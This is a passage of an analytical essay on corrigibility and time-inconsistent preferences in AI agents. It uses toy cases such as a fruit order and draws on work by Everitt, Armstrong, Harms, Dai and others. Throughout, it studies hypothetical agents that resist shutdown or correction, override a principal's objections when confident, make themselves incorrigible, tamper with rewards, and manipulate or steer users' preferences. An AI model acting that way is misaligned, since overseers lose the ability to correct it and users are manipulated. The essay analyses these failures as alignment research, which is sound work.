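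The time at which the process term is fixed also matters. Everitt and colleagues conclude that making a reward function depend on the whole history of actions and observations doesn't generally prevent an agent from tampering with it. Once the agent has replaced the function, the old one can't penalise it. A decision-time score doesn't have this weakness, because it uses Monday's preferences to rate the entire plan, including any tampering, before the agent begins.

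*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) combines protection with correction in another way. It describes an agent that has an incentive to keep its reward function from drifting, and proves that the agent is corrigible in worlds that meet a certain condition. Its correction term is the difference between the values the agent expects under its normal and shutdown reward functions. In the fruit order, a similar correction would give the agent 4 points for leaving Tuesday's choice open, making waiting worth 6, as much as signing the contract. But the designer adds these points to make the two options equal, whether or not Mara cares about keeping her choice, so the result is no longer purely a decision-time score.

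An agent may also try to preserve its model of the world. Suppose the model represents a 90% chance of one situation and a 10% chance of another as (0.9, 0.1), and after retraining represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these numbers as input would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. Everitt and colleagues show that a TI-considering agent may therefore have a reason to preserve its model, while a TI-ignoring agent has no such reason if its model is private and the reward function is fixed. Byrnes's sketch relies on a learned concept of control, so an agent built that way might resist retraining even if nobody wanted to change its goal.

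### From a reward function to a person

All three assumptions are more plausible for a program than for a person.

| Assumption | Why a person's preferences violate it |
|---|---|
| Private | Mara acts on her preferences herself |
| Uninformative | Mara may want oranges because she has heard about a sale |
| State-based | Mara has preferences about what she will prefer later |

The failure of the first assumption matters most. If Mara comes to prefer oranges, she might call the supplier herself and cancel the apples. The agent's action can then affect which fruit arrives by changing Mara's preferences, and therefore what she does. This causal path doesn't include any later choice by the agent, so even a TI-ignoring agent takes it into account. Since the agent scores plans by Mara's preferences on Monday, it has a reason to keep her preferring apples.

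The results apply best to the agent's stored record of what Mara wants. If nobody else reads the record, it affects the world only through the agent, so a TI-ignoring agent with a state-based score has no reason to falsify it or block updates to it. The agent may still have reasons to influence Mara.

### Treating updates as evidence

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan for corrections without resisting them. In what they call direct learning, the agent tries to satisfy a fixed set of intended preferences that it can't observe, and it treats what the user says or does as evidence about them. On the grid, such an agent goes to a trustworthy user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It has no reason to resist correction, because correction helps it pursue the goal it already has.

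If the user's messages meet similar assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence them is to make them more informative. This can still cause harm, because an agent could interrogate someone forcefully to find out what she wants. The agent will also ignore a message it considers uninformative, so it may ignore a correction it should have accepted if the designer has given it a wrong account of how people's messages relate to their preferences.

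Direct learning works well if Tuesday's call clears up a misunderstanding about Monday's order, but less well if Mara has changed her mind. It assumes that she has one fixed set of preferences, so the agent has to treat one of her orders as poor evidence of what she wanted all along.

Another design uses the reward function that the user would have given the agent if it had followed a safe, fixed policy. On the grid, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, so the agent predicts that the user would have asked for diamonds and collects them. But the agent may disregard a real update that wouldn't have happened under the safe policy.

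Everitt and colleagues suggest combining these designs with TI-ignoring planning. The agent would learn what the user wants but have no reason to prevent changes to the way it learns. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch it off and give the agent a reward function directly.

### An agent that serves whoever is alive

In the fruit order, Mara can at least complain on Tuesday if she gets apples. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* considers an AI that serves everyone, including people who may not have been born when it decides.

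Dai starts with an AI that maximises the total satisfaction of everyone who exists in the history it brings about. It might kill everyone and create new people who are easier to satisfy, or persuade the existing people to be content with the world as it is. He then tries counting only the people who exist at the time of the decision. New people no longer add to the score, so the AI no longer has that reason to create them.

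But the score now changes whenever someone is born or dies. Judged by its current score, the AI would do best to rewrite itself immediately so that it always serves the people alive at that moment, $T_0$. It would then be consistent from then on. Dai asks whether the preferences of the people alive at some arbitrary time should shape the whole future, and doubts that a utilitarian would accept this.

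One reply was that people already care about later generations, so their fixed preferences would include some of that concern. How much this helps depends on how much they care. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents want a stadium on an empty site and 40 want a wood. In fifty years, 30 of the 100 residents will want the stadium and 70 the wood. If the present residents count each future resident's wish as $w$ times one of their own, the stadium leads by $20 - 40w$. An AI that served only the present residents would therefore build the stadium if $w$ was below 1/2.

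A commenter on Dai's post proposed what was in effect a refreshed decision-time score. The AI would judge each decision only by people's current preferences. For example, it would use a tribe's present preferences to decide whether to industrialise it, and if it did, it would judge later decisions by the tribe's new preferences. Another commenter asked what would keep the AI from immediately changing itself to care only about the preferences people had at that point. The proposer conceded that the idea didn't work in the simple form he had hoped.

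Someone else objected that only a badly programmed AI would rewrite itself in this way. The phrase "current utility function" could mean a function that uses the preferences of $T_0$ throughout, or one that uses each date's preferences on that date. This is a fair point, and an AI that rates each later outcome by the preferences people hold at that time has no reason to freeze its score. However, it is then maximising something like Carroll and colleagues' real-time reward, which can favour making people easier to please.

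TI-ignoring planning is another way to avoid the dilemma. An AI that already plans as if its later choices will follow today's score gains nothing by rewriting itself. But it wastes effort, as in the fruit order. The wasted effort could include long projects for people who will die before the projects finish.

### Kosoy's case for freezing

Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, asks what to do about a person who is inconsistent even though her tastes never change. She has a long-term reward $R^l$ and a short-term reward $R^s$, which covers pleasures such as food and drugs. At turn $t$ she values the future at

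$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \left(\gamma_l^{\tau} R^l_{t+\tau} + \gamma_s^{\tau} R^s_{t+\tau}\right)$$

where $0 < \gamma_s < \gamma_l \leq 1$, so the value of short-term rewards fades faster with distance. With a single discount rate, starting the sum again each turn would only rescale it and her choices would stay the same. With two rates, her plans can change.

Suppose $\gamma_l = 0.9$ and $\gamma_s = 0.5$, and tomorrow she must choose between a pleasure worth 3 and long-term progress worth 2. Today the pleasure counts as 1.5 and the progress as 1.8, so she resolves to make progress. Tomorrow they count as 3 and 2, so she takes the pleasure.

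Armstrong objects that freezing today's valuation for all later turns, the obvious solution, would nearly eliminate pleasure from the agent's life. With the numbers above, a pleasure ten turns away has only about 0.3% of the weight of an equally large long-term reward on the same turn. Giving both rewards the same discount rate would have the opposite fault, because she would plan her life around pleasures far more than she does now.

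He also considers a new reward function that keeps roughly her usual mix of pleasure and progress but lets her pursue both more efficiently. The right mix depends on how she sees herself. She might want to be rid of her pleasures if she regards them as sins, in which case freezing would suit her, but she would want to keep them if she regards them as quirks. A commenter on *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* doubted that the formula describes human decisions well enough to help people who want to change their values.

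Vanessa Kosoy replied to Armstrong that freezing seems to be the correct answer "by definition". If she follows a utility function and has to design a new agent now, it is rational to give it the same function, because that choice will usually score highest under her current function.

Her argument is sound for someone building a successor purely to serve her present goals, and the TI-considering agent follows the same reasoning when it signs the apple contract. But the argument doesn't show that the preferences held at any particular moment should be fixed. By the same definition, the person in Armstrong's model could correctly use it today to give up tomorrow's pleasure and again tomorrow to give that pleasure its full weight.

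An agent that freezes the score can still respond to what people later want. If Monday's Mara would give up more than 4 points to keep her choice open, the successor that best serves Monday's preferences buys oranges when she asks for them. Kosoy's argument then favours an agent that defers to Mara on the fruit. A conflict remains if Mara later changes her mind about deference, for instance if she decides that the agent should hold her to her orders after all.

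### Whether an agent that cares about today would rewrite tomorrow's

Max Harms has proposed building AI whose only goal is to be corrigible, and he has considered having it prioritize the principal's present values and commands over past or future ones. A commenter objected that an AI that cares only about the current step would have an incentive to modify itself to keep caring about that step forever. The commenter thought the AI might keep pursuing the task it received at the first step, or it might not care about anything that happens later, which could make it worse at long-range planning.

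The objection is strongest against an AI that uses today's preferences to rate the whole future. If an AI values only today's events, it gains nothing by rewriting tomorrow's AI. The commenter thought even this AI might modify itself, but acknowledged that influencing the past from the future is hard.

Harms gave two answers. The first was that this doesn't seem like how a corrigible agent would behave. If such an agent believed its principal didn't know that tomorrow's AI would answer to tomorrow's principal, it would tell her and ask whether she wanted to fix this. If she already knew, it would leave things as they were, since she could change them herself.

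This is a good description of how the agent should behave, but it isn't an argument that a score would produce that behaviour. The commenter asked whether an agent with this kind of goal would stay corrigible, and the answer assumes it would.

His second answer was that the outcome depends on what the principal's action conveys. The AI will modify itself to serve her present self above her later selves if her action conveys that she wants this, but not if it conveys that she wants tomorrow's AI to respond to tomorrow's self. Harms acknowledged a problem with commands such as "make paperclips". In his mathematics, the AI interprets a command by considering what people with various possible values would say. If almost everyone who would give that command cares only about paperclips, the AI may conclude that it should make itself incorrigible.

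Harms has since withdrawn the formula behind this answer, which was meant to measure a person's power over the world. Part of the formula subtracts the value of outcomes in which the person's actions match her values. An AI can therefore raise the measure by making the world as bad as possible whenever it sees such a match, as it normally does. Harms noted that an easy way to do this would start with the AI making itself incorrigible.

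The idea that the principal's action matters doesn't depend on that formula and also holds for a decision-time score. Suppose Mara will certainly switch to oranges, but the agent doesn't know how much she minds losing her choice. Of the people who would give Monday's order, a proportion $r$ wouldn't mind at all, and the rest would mind by 10 points. Signing the contract is then worth $6r - 4(1-r) = 10r - 4$ on average, compared with 2 for waiting, so the agent signs if $r$ is above 0.6.

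So Harms is right that self-modification isn't inevitable, but his reply depends heavily on the agent's guess about $r$. An order for apples gives the agent very little evidence about whether the person wants to be free to cancel it. Unless Mara has told the agent what she thinks about this, it has to rely on assumptions about people in general.

The agent can also ask Mara, as Harms's first answer describes. If $r$ is 0.5, it would wait without asking, for an expected value of 2. If it asks and gets an honest answer, it can sign for those who don't mind and wait for those who do, for an average of 4. Asking is worth up to 2 points, so a decision-time score gives the agent a reason to do it. But the more confident the agent is, the less it gains from asking. If $r$ is 0.95, asking is worth only 0.3. An agent that subtracted 0.5 points for interrupting Mara would sign without asking, and 1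 in 20 people in her position would lose a choice they strongly wanted to keep.

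## Reasons to influence people that remain

An agent that uses a decision-time score gains nothing by making Mara easier to please, because the score leaves out her later opinion of the result. It can still have reasons to influence her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warns that an AI system that optimises for a person's current preferences may shift or manipulate those preferences in undesirable ways.

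The remaining reasons to influence Mara come from $h$ and $\theta_t$ in the formula $S_t(\pi) = E[V(h;\theta_t)\mid\pi]$. The history $h$ includes her later preferences, which she may care about today. It also includes her later actions, which depend on her preferences and circumstances at that time. The agent can't observe $\theta_t$ directly, so it has to infer her current preferences from answers that its own questions affect.

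### Four routes to influence

Mara may want to change. Suppose she hates checking her accounts and wishes she enjoyed it. If coming to enjoy it is worth 5 points to her today, any plan that brings this about gains 5 points. A process term doesn't block this influence, and usually shouldn't, since she wants the change. But it can rule out some methods. If she dislikes being tricked into the change enough to take 8 points off the plan, the agent does better to offer her lessons.

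Mara may also cancel a plan that scores well by her present preferences. Suppose she orders a six-month renovation, worth 10 by those preferences if the agent finishes it and −4 if she cancels halfway. With a 30% chance that she will lose enthusiasm and cancel, the plan is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 4 = 5.8$. If the agent keeps her from talking to a friend who regrets his own renovation, the chance falls to 5% and the value rises to 9.3. The agent therefore gains 3.5 points by keeping her preferences from changing. A process term prevents this if she objects to the interference by more than 3.5 points, but the term has to cover omissions too, because the agent could get the same result by never mentioning that the friend had called.

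Third, the agent could influence the answers from which it infers Mara's preferences. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways to do this, such as asking when people are tired, using ambiguous words, or choosing whom to ask. A process term is a weak defence against this, because the agent infers the term from the same answers. If its questions make Mara seem unconcerned about leading questions, it will keep asking them.

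The agent may also steer what Mara does without changing what she values. Suppose it needs her signature on a loan and presents the papers at the end of a fourteen-hour shift, when she will sign without reading them. A process term that counts only changes in her preferences has no effect on this plan. A term that counts whether she decides with a clear head would block it if she cares enough about that.

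Max Harms, whose proposal for a purely corrigible AI came up earlier, has discussed a case of this last kind. A commenter asked why his AI wouldn't get a person to order pizza every time if pizza were the easiest thing to supply. Harms answered that his measure of a person's power depends on the link between her values and her actions. If she orders pizza whatever she values, the two averages the measure compares are equal, so her power is zero. He later withdrew that measure, but a process term could still rate how much Mara's choices depend on her own values.

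### Comparing people with how they would be if the agent did nothing

A process term against manipulation needs some way to recognise it. Harms tried to define one by comparing the principal's values under the agent's policy, $\pi$, with the values she would have under $\pi_0$, a policy of doing nothing. If $\theta$ stands for her values, his formula is

$$\text{manipulation}(\pi) = \frac{1 + \max(0, -\text{empowerment}(\pi))}{\text{sim}(P(\theta\mid\pi),\,P(\theta\mid\pi_0))} - 1$$

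Empowerment is how much the policy raises her expected power compared with doing nothing. The similarity term, sim, runs from 1 for identical probability distributions to 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The result is 0 if she loses no power and her values have the same probability distribution as they would have had anyway. It rises if she loses power or the agent shifts her values. Harms added the comparison of values because an agent that cared only about people's power would reshape their values completely if that made them more powerful.

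He gives one possible similarity function, $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose Mara will come to want either a bigger bakery or a small one, and nothing the agent does reduces her power.

| What the agent does | Chance that she wants a bigger bakery | Chance if the agent does nothing | Similarity | Manipulation |
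|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters her into expanding | 90% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Teaches her about business, after which she decides to expand | 90% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Keeps out a pushy salesman of bakery equipment | 50% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Keeps him out and delivers his sales pitch itself | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows come out the same because the formula compares only where her values end up. Harms conceded this fault when he proposed the measure. The measure discourages the agent from helping people develop their values in ways they would endorse, even by something as benign as talking about the history of philosophy. The agent might even brainwash people into unlearning what they had learned from it.

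Wei Dai quoted the admission about teaching and added the problem in the third row, that the agent can't defend people against manipulation by others because it has to keep their values close to what they would have been without it. He thought this would hold even if they asked for protection. He also asked what a world with an idle agent would look like and how people's values would develop there. Harms had already noticed that the owner of an idle AI would probably switch it off and build another. This is awkward because, if the replacement would have changed the owner's values over the years, the original has a reason to make the same changes.

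Harms agreed with Dai and called his own version "obviously inadequate". He added that the agent couldn't even give people general tools for protecting themselves, and that it might manipulate them on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done so, as in the last row.

His suggested repair is to make the comparison over a single time step. Suppose that every minute a quantum coin gives the agent a one in $10^{30}$ chance of doing nothing for that minute. The measure would then compare Mara's values with what they would be if the agent had done nothing for a minute, which is almost exactly what she values now. The agent could build her a secure fortress on request, and could keep out the salesman, because one minute without its help would hardly alter her values.

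However, the repair weakens the protection against slow influence. Moving Mara from 50% to 90% in one step gives a divergence of about 0.37, but moving her one percentage point at a time, with a fresh comparison at each of the forty steps, gives a total of only about 0.01. Harms favours roughly the kind of agent that cares only about the present step, and such an agent has no use for a long campaign of influence. An agent that rates the whole future by today's preferences might well benefit from one, and a comparison over one step would let it slowly teach or manipulate people.

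Another commenter proposed allowing the agent the amount of influence that is normal for its task. If someone asks it to teach her philosophy, it should neither prevent her from ever changing her mind nor use subtle framings to push her toward a particular view. Harms liked the idea but worried that a propagandist might pay AI systems to brainwash their principals, and that the agent might use all the influence it was allowed for this purpose. The commenter replied that the kind of influence should also be typical, and that the agent could refer such offers to the principal. She might welcome some of them, such as an insurance company's offer to pay her if she stops smoking.

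Dai argued more broadly that an agent can't tell whether it is manipulating people unless it understands their values. This weakens one attraction of corrigibility, which is that designers wouldn't first have to work out what people value. Harms conceded that under his formula the agent would need at least a rough understanding of those values, though he still thought it could start without one. A decision-time score needs an estimate of $\theta_t$ to rank any plan, so it lacks this attraction from the start.

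### Serving wishes and following instructions

Harms uses himself as an example of someone who wants to change. On Monday, he would like his Tuesday self to want to want to exercise, but he is wary of self-modification and doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to bring this about. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should not act on that wish and should just follow his instructions, even if his mistrust is unjustified. An AI that does whatever its principal wants might manipulate his Tuesday self.

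A decision-time score can produce the second behaviour because the formula uses Max's values but the agent's probabilities. Suppose the new motivation is worth 6 to Max, and he thinks the procedure has a one in ten chance of doing damage worth −100. He would value the plan at $0.9 \times 6 - 0.1 \times 100 = -4.6$. If the agent is sure that the procedure is safe, it scores the plan at 6. Max's mistrust doesn't affect the score because it is a belief about the risk. It would count only if he also minded the procedure itself or being overruled about it.

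A process term can therefore cover the case, but only if it expresses the right preference. If Max would give up more than 6 points to stop the agent from interfering with his brain without his permission, the agent leaves his neurons alone. Following instructions would protect him even if the agent underestimated how much he cared.

A commenter had described corrigibility as wanting what the principal wants at each moment. He replied that he both wants and doesn't want someone to manipulate him into exercising, and that a good assistant would notice the conflict and ask. Harms doubted that this gave a clear rule. He asked whether the AI should act on a desire that Max writes in his diary, and what would happen if it could read Max's innermost desires with tiny machines and arrange the world to match. An AI that was confident it knew better wouldn't stop when Max told it to shut down, because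 shutting down would be a poor way to give him what he wants.

The commenter accepted that an AI could satisfy someone's wants in the wrong sense, for example by putting that person in a machine that simulates a heroic life. He preferred an AI that follows instructions and guesses as little as possible, though he acknowledged that this leaves much of the difficulty to the people in charge.

### An agent that thinks it already knows

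The AI that won't shut down is an instance of a general problem. *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why an agent that is unsure of its principal's preferences may not welcome correction, even though it could learn about them from an objection.

Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is correct and that people know which. It starts to pursue the first goal, sees its programmers walking towards the off-switch, and concludes that this goal is wrong. Letting them take over now looks attractive, even if they are less capable than the AI, as long as the possible goals are very different and people would pursue the correct one fairly well. If the only possible goals were making paperclips and making staples, the AI would probably do better to fill half the universe with each than to let people decide.

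But the AI can also keep watching people until it knows which goal is correct, and then pursue that goal without them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that has somehow learned to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When they try to shut it down, it asks what colour they like, hears "red", and carries on with red paperclips. If two equally likely theories of the correct goal remain, guessing secures about half the value the AI could achieve, so handing over control is better than guessing if people would secure more than half. But the AI can secure nearly all of the value by finding out which theory is correct before it acts.

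The AI can also foresee that it will know more later. It then has a reason to avoid shutdown today, while it is still unsure, so that it can act on what it learns.

Designers can't easily avoid this problem by keeping the AI uncertain about the correct goal. If people's behaviour carries no information about that goal, the AI has no reason to think that human control would serve it. Once the AI has learned everything it can, it will weight the remaining possible goals by their probabilities and pursue the mixture as if it were a single known goal.

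An invented example shows how the problem affects a decision-time score. Mara's agent plans to move her customer records to a new system. The move is worth 10 if the agent has understood her preferences and −20 if it hasn't. Stopping is worth 0. Mara objects to 90% of bad plans and, by mistake, to 10% of good ones.

| Agent's confidence before she objects | Confidence after she objects | Value of carrying on | What it does |
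|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | −5 | Stops |
| 99% | 92% | 7.5 | Carries on |

The agent overrides Mara whenever its initial confidence is above about 95%. If the score includes a process term for how much she minds being ignored, and that term subtracts more than 10 points, the agent stops however confident it is that the plan is good. But the size of that term is part of the agent's estimate of $\theta_t$. If the agent is wrongly sure that the term subtracts only 2 points, it will ignore her at 99% confidence, even though her objection could have corrected that estimate. Updating the score at each decision doesn't help if the agent misreads her new preferences in the same way.

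*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports an exchange with Yudkowsky in which Stuart Russell, whose group at Berkeley studies AI systems that learn their goals from people, rejected the argument. Russell said an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the right one from the beginning. In his group's model, the AI announces what it intends to do and lets people switch it off, unless it is already certain how they will decide. He also said that if the AI's final goal differed from people's true preferences by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they would achieve alone.

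Yudkowsky replied that the AI would stop deferring once it expected that looking for more evidence wasn't worthwhile, even if it was still uncertain. He also thinks that any learning rule anyone can state today would leave the AI far from human values when it stopped deferring. An AI with a perfect rule wouldn't need correction, but if the designers had left something out of the rule, the AI wouldn't let them add it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* identifies the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct.

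Whether more answers improve a decision-time score depends on the kind of error. They can reduce the inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues measured, but they don't fix a mistaken rule for turning answers into preferences, because the agent interprets every new answer by the same rule. *Problem of fully updated deference* suggests that the agent would need to believe that its conclusions will be wrong even after it has taken that belief into account, and reports no working design for such an agent.

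### Choosing which values to learn

An agent that is still uncertain has the opposite incentive, to influence what it will learn. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection and illustrates it with an agent that sees a 50% chance that morality requires baking people cakes and a 50% chance that it requires killing them. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which view is right before it acts.

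Suppose the agent rates its future actions by its present mixture of values. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which is worth 0.5 under that mixture. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

The agent mistakenly treats uncertainty about the right values as a settled preference for a bit of each. If it instead rates each answer's result by the values that the answer shows to be correct, asking is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$. Similarly, an agent that scores plans by Mara's preferences at the time of decision, but is unsure whether she wants apples or oranges, shouldn't act as if she half wanted each.

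Correcting this mistake isn't enough. Suppose the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake", but its design counts the question as open until someone actually answers. Asking is now worth 1 and staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. To rule this out, Armstrong requires that no action change the probability the agent expects to give to any set of values:

$$E[P(C(u)\mid a)] = P(C(u))$$

Here $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function, and $a$ is any action the agent could take. He calls this conservation of expected ethics. An answer can still change the agent's opinion a lot, but if the agent already knows what the answer will be, it must already believe that answer.

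Even this leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't know which is easier, so its expected value is 1.5. If a reliable source then tells it that the moral option is the hard one, its expected value drops to 1, so it would rather not hear this. The equation still holds, because cake and death remain equally likely to be right. Armstrong therefore requires the same balance conditional on every fact, but he isn't sure how to build such an agent or whether the condition is too strict to be useful.

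How the agent treats Mara's answers determines whether a decision-time score meets his first condition. Suppose she can afford either a new shopfront or a new oven, and the agent can deliver either one. The shopfront is worth 9 to her if she wants it, the oven is worth 5 if she wants that, and the wrong choice is worth 0. The agent thinks she is equally likely to want either. She states her true preference when asked a neutral question, but when asked a leading question she says "the shopfront" 80% of the time, whatever she wants.

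| How the agent treats her answer | Neutral question | Leading question | Which it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence of what she already wanted | 7 | 4.5 | Neutral |
| As the definition of what she wants | 7 | 8.2 | Leading |

In the first row, the leading question is useless because the answer gives the agent no information about her preference, so the agent has to fit the shopfront without knowing what she wants. In the second row, her answer counts as correct by definition, so the agent prefers the question that usually gets the easier answer. If her preference existed before the question, the agent has no reason to rig the question, as long as it knows how its questions affect her answers.

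### Making the agent indifferent to changes

Since he had no general way to build an agent that met his conditions, Armstrong also described a rougher method that adjusts the agent's score whenever its values change. The agent follows a utility function $u$ until a signal tells it to follow $v$. A random event has a minute chance of blocking the signal for good. If the signal gets through, the agent's new score, apart from constants carried over from earlier changes, is

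$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u)$$

where $u \to v$ means that the signal got through and $u \to u$ that it didn't. The second term takes away what the agent expects to gain under its new values, and the third pays it what it would have expected under the old ones.

In the earlier fruit order, an agent that has paid the apple supplier's fee expects 7 from buying apples if its values stay the same. If it switches to Mara's Tuesday preferences, oranges are worth 5. The adjustment subtracts 5 and adds 7, so the agent expects 7 either way and gains nothing by blocking or causing the signal. It also gains nothing by influencing which new values it will receive, so it has no reason to ask leading questions just to get particular values.

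Armstrong acknowledges that the method has drawbacks. Before the change, the agent plans like a TI-ignoring agent, so it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. It might take apart the equipment that carries the signal if it needs the materials, and it might build helpers that lack the adjustment.

Indifference also covers only the signal to the agent. If Mara can cancel the renovation herself, the agent still loses if she changes her mind, so it has a reason to keep her away from her friend. Harms makes a similar complaint about an agent indifferent to its stop button. People can hinder its plans in many other ways, so it still gains by winning their trust and making them docile.

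### When asking helps to create the preference

The shopfront example assumed that Mara preferred one option before the agent asked. Much psychological research suggests that she may not have. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences on the spot, influenced by wording and context, and concludes that "elicitation is itself an intervention". In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. Stated preferences can also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

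Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a related view from philosophy, arguing that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as whether a choice is healthy, honest or beautiful. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each value, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. If she can't weigh them against each other, she has no complete ranking for an agent to discover.

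This is a serious objection to decision-time scoring. The case for $\theta_t$ was that no plan can change it. But if asking Mara about the shopfront partly creates her preference for it, the agent's choice of question partly determines the standard it will use. The agent again has a reason to make her easier to please, now in the conversation before the plan instead of the months after it. Treating her answer as evidence doesn't solve this, because there was no earlier preference for the answer to reveal. Staying silent doesn't either, since a guess about an unformed preference is no more accurate than the answer to a leading question.

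Kanwal and Tran respond by limiting how a system may change people, including how far it may shift their preferences and beliefs. They call these limits meta-preferences. Mara may have no settled view on ovens and still be quite sure that she doesn't want an agent to choose its questions for its own convenience. A process term can include that preference, as long as it covers the conversation in which the agent learns what she wants. One of their limits, reflective endorsement, doesn't suit a decision-time score because it judges the course of events by the person's final preferences. If it were the only limit, an agent could satisfy it by persuading her to approve.

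Another partial answer is to use informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she knew more or thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this approach useful when people are learning about themselves or the world. They point out that it doesn't settle cases where someone's values really change and neither the old nor the new ones are better informed.

The best reply is to accept that there may be no exact $\theta_t$ and replace it with $\Theta_t$, the set of preferences that Mara might express now in response to questions she would consider fair. If the same plan ranks first under every member of the set, the agent can act without further discussion. If the ranking depends on the question, the agent should tell her so, show her both ways of looking at the choice, and let her decide. It then gains nothing by picking the convenient wording, because the other fair wordings also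 count.

This works best where the stakes are clearest. Mara would probably object to being locked out of her accounts for a week under any fair wording of the question. Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Keswani and colleagues likewise found that answers about kidney patients were steadier when nearly all the facts favoured the same patient. So the range should be narrow for the manipulations that matter most and wide for close calls such as the oven and the shopfront.

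Under this reply, someone must still decide which questions are fair, and Mara's opinion on that may depend on how the agent asks. A designer could settle part of this in advance, for instance by requiring the agent to present gains and losses together. If the designer counts too many questions as fair, few plans will rank first under all of them, and the agent will keep handing back decisions that Mara hired it to make.

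## How long the moment of decision lasts, and whether other times should count

A decision-time score depends on what Mara prefers when the agent chooses, but everything the agent knows about her preferences comes from earlier. Her order for oranges takes time to reach the agent, so an agent that followed only orders given at the exact instant it chooses would never do anything. Extending that instant to the length of a phone call wouldn't help much, because the agent would stop following the order thirty seconds after she hung up.

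The blog post that introduced the example of ordering apples and then oranges discusses this difficulty. It takes up a question that Harms (2024) left unanswered in *Open Corrigibility Questions*: if an agent has to respect yesterday's commands anyway, why should today's take priority when the two conflict?

The agent could assume that Mara still wants oranges because she hasn't said otherwise. According to the post, such guesses lead back to the problem of fully updated deference. But a decision-time score needs some such guess, because a command is over as soon as Mara gives it. Preferences usually last for hours or years, so an order from two minutes ago is good evidence of what she wants now. The guess does little harm as long as her next command replaces it.

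### Why a later command should win

One possible reason to count only the principal's present preferences is that only the present principal exists. That would make a fruit order depend on a disputed theory of time, since some philosophers think past moments are as real as the present one. It would also mean that yesterday's commands have no authority even when nothing contradicts them.

Mara also usually knows more on Tuesday than she did on Monday, but that doesn't fully explain why the agent should follow Tuesday's order. She will probably know even more on Wednesday, so by the same reasoning the agent could refuse Tuesday's order because she may soon change her mind. A narrower argument relies only on what she knows about her own orders. On Tuesday she can know that she asked for apples on Monday, and why, but on Monday she couldn't be certain that she would ask for oranges. Yet even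 if she has forgotten her reasons for Monday's order, the agent should still buy oranges.

Law has a similar rule, *lex posterior derogat priori*, under which a later law repeals an earlier one that contradicts it. One justification, credited to the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, is that the legislature presumably knows about the old law and means to override it. Peter Suber has objected that it is unclear why only the newer statute has this power, and why an old one can't easily repeal its successors in advance. The same objection applies to preferences, since Mara could have said on Monday that she wanted apples regardless of what she said on Tuesday.

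A more promising difference is that the present principal can respond to what the agent is doing. Monday's Mara can leave a note, but it won't cover problems she didn't foresee. Nor can the note prove that she wrote it, because a forger could add a line saying she did. Tuesday's Mara can answer the agent's questions and correct its mistakes.

### The lasting person and her moments

The word "principal" could refer to the lasting person, to that person at a moving time (such as Mara 24 hours ago), or to that person at a fixed time (such as noon on 1 January 2026). An agent that serves the person at a fixed time has a frozen score, and the post calls such an agent clearly incorrigible. An agent with a refreshed decision-time score serves the person at a moving time, with as little lag as communication allows.

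The post favours treating the person an assistant serves as one person who lasts over time. When we say an assistant answers to Joe, we don't mean that it answers to Joe at 1:37:04 pm and then to a different Joe a second later. But Mara, taken as one lasting person, asked for both apples and oranges, so serving her still requires a rule for combining her commands. The post compares five types of agent.

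| Agent | Which command comes first | What it buys after Tuesday's order | The post's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The latest | Oranges | Corrigible |
| Past-favouring | The one from a chosen past time | Apples at first | Corrigible unless that time is extremely remote |
| Delayed | The latest, after a wait | Apples until the wait is over | Corrigible unless the wait is extremely long |
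| Time-neutral | None, since all count equally | Undecided, with one command for each | Incorrigible |
| Reverse | The earliest | Apples | Incorrigible |

The time-neutral agent is incorrigible because it never gives old commands less weight. Suppose it asks Mara every day for a year which fruit she wants, and she says apples 364 times. On the last day the price of apples rises sharply and she says oranges. She would have to repeat that order another 364 times before oranges had a majority.

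Whether an agent that favours past commands will accept corrections depends on whether the time it favours moves forward. An agent that always gives priority to yesterday's commands will switch to oranges on Wednesday, but one that permanently gives priority to a particular Monday's commands will never accept a correction to what Mara said that day.

From these cases, the post tentatively concludes that corrigibility doesn't strictly require giving priority to the present. It does require that the principal remain able to correct the agent, so the agent must eventually follow the later of two contradictory commands.

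### When a correction arrives too late

The post accepts a delay of a millisecond and rejects one of billions of years, but leaves open where to draw the line. The length of the delay matters less than what the agent can do in the meantime. A one-day delay is harmless if the agent orders fruit once a week, but an hour is far too long if it can empty Mara's bank account in a minute. A better test is whether a correction takes effect before the agent does something irreversible. The ability to correct the agent is what matters, and a fast agent has to give the latest command priority almost immediately to preserve it.

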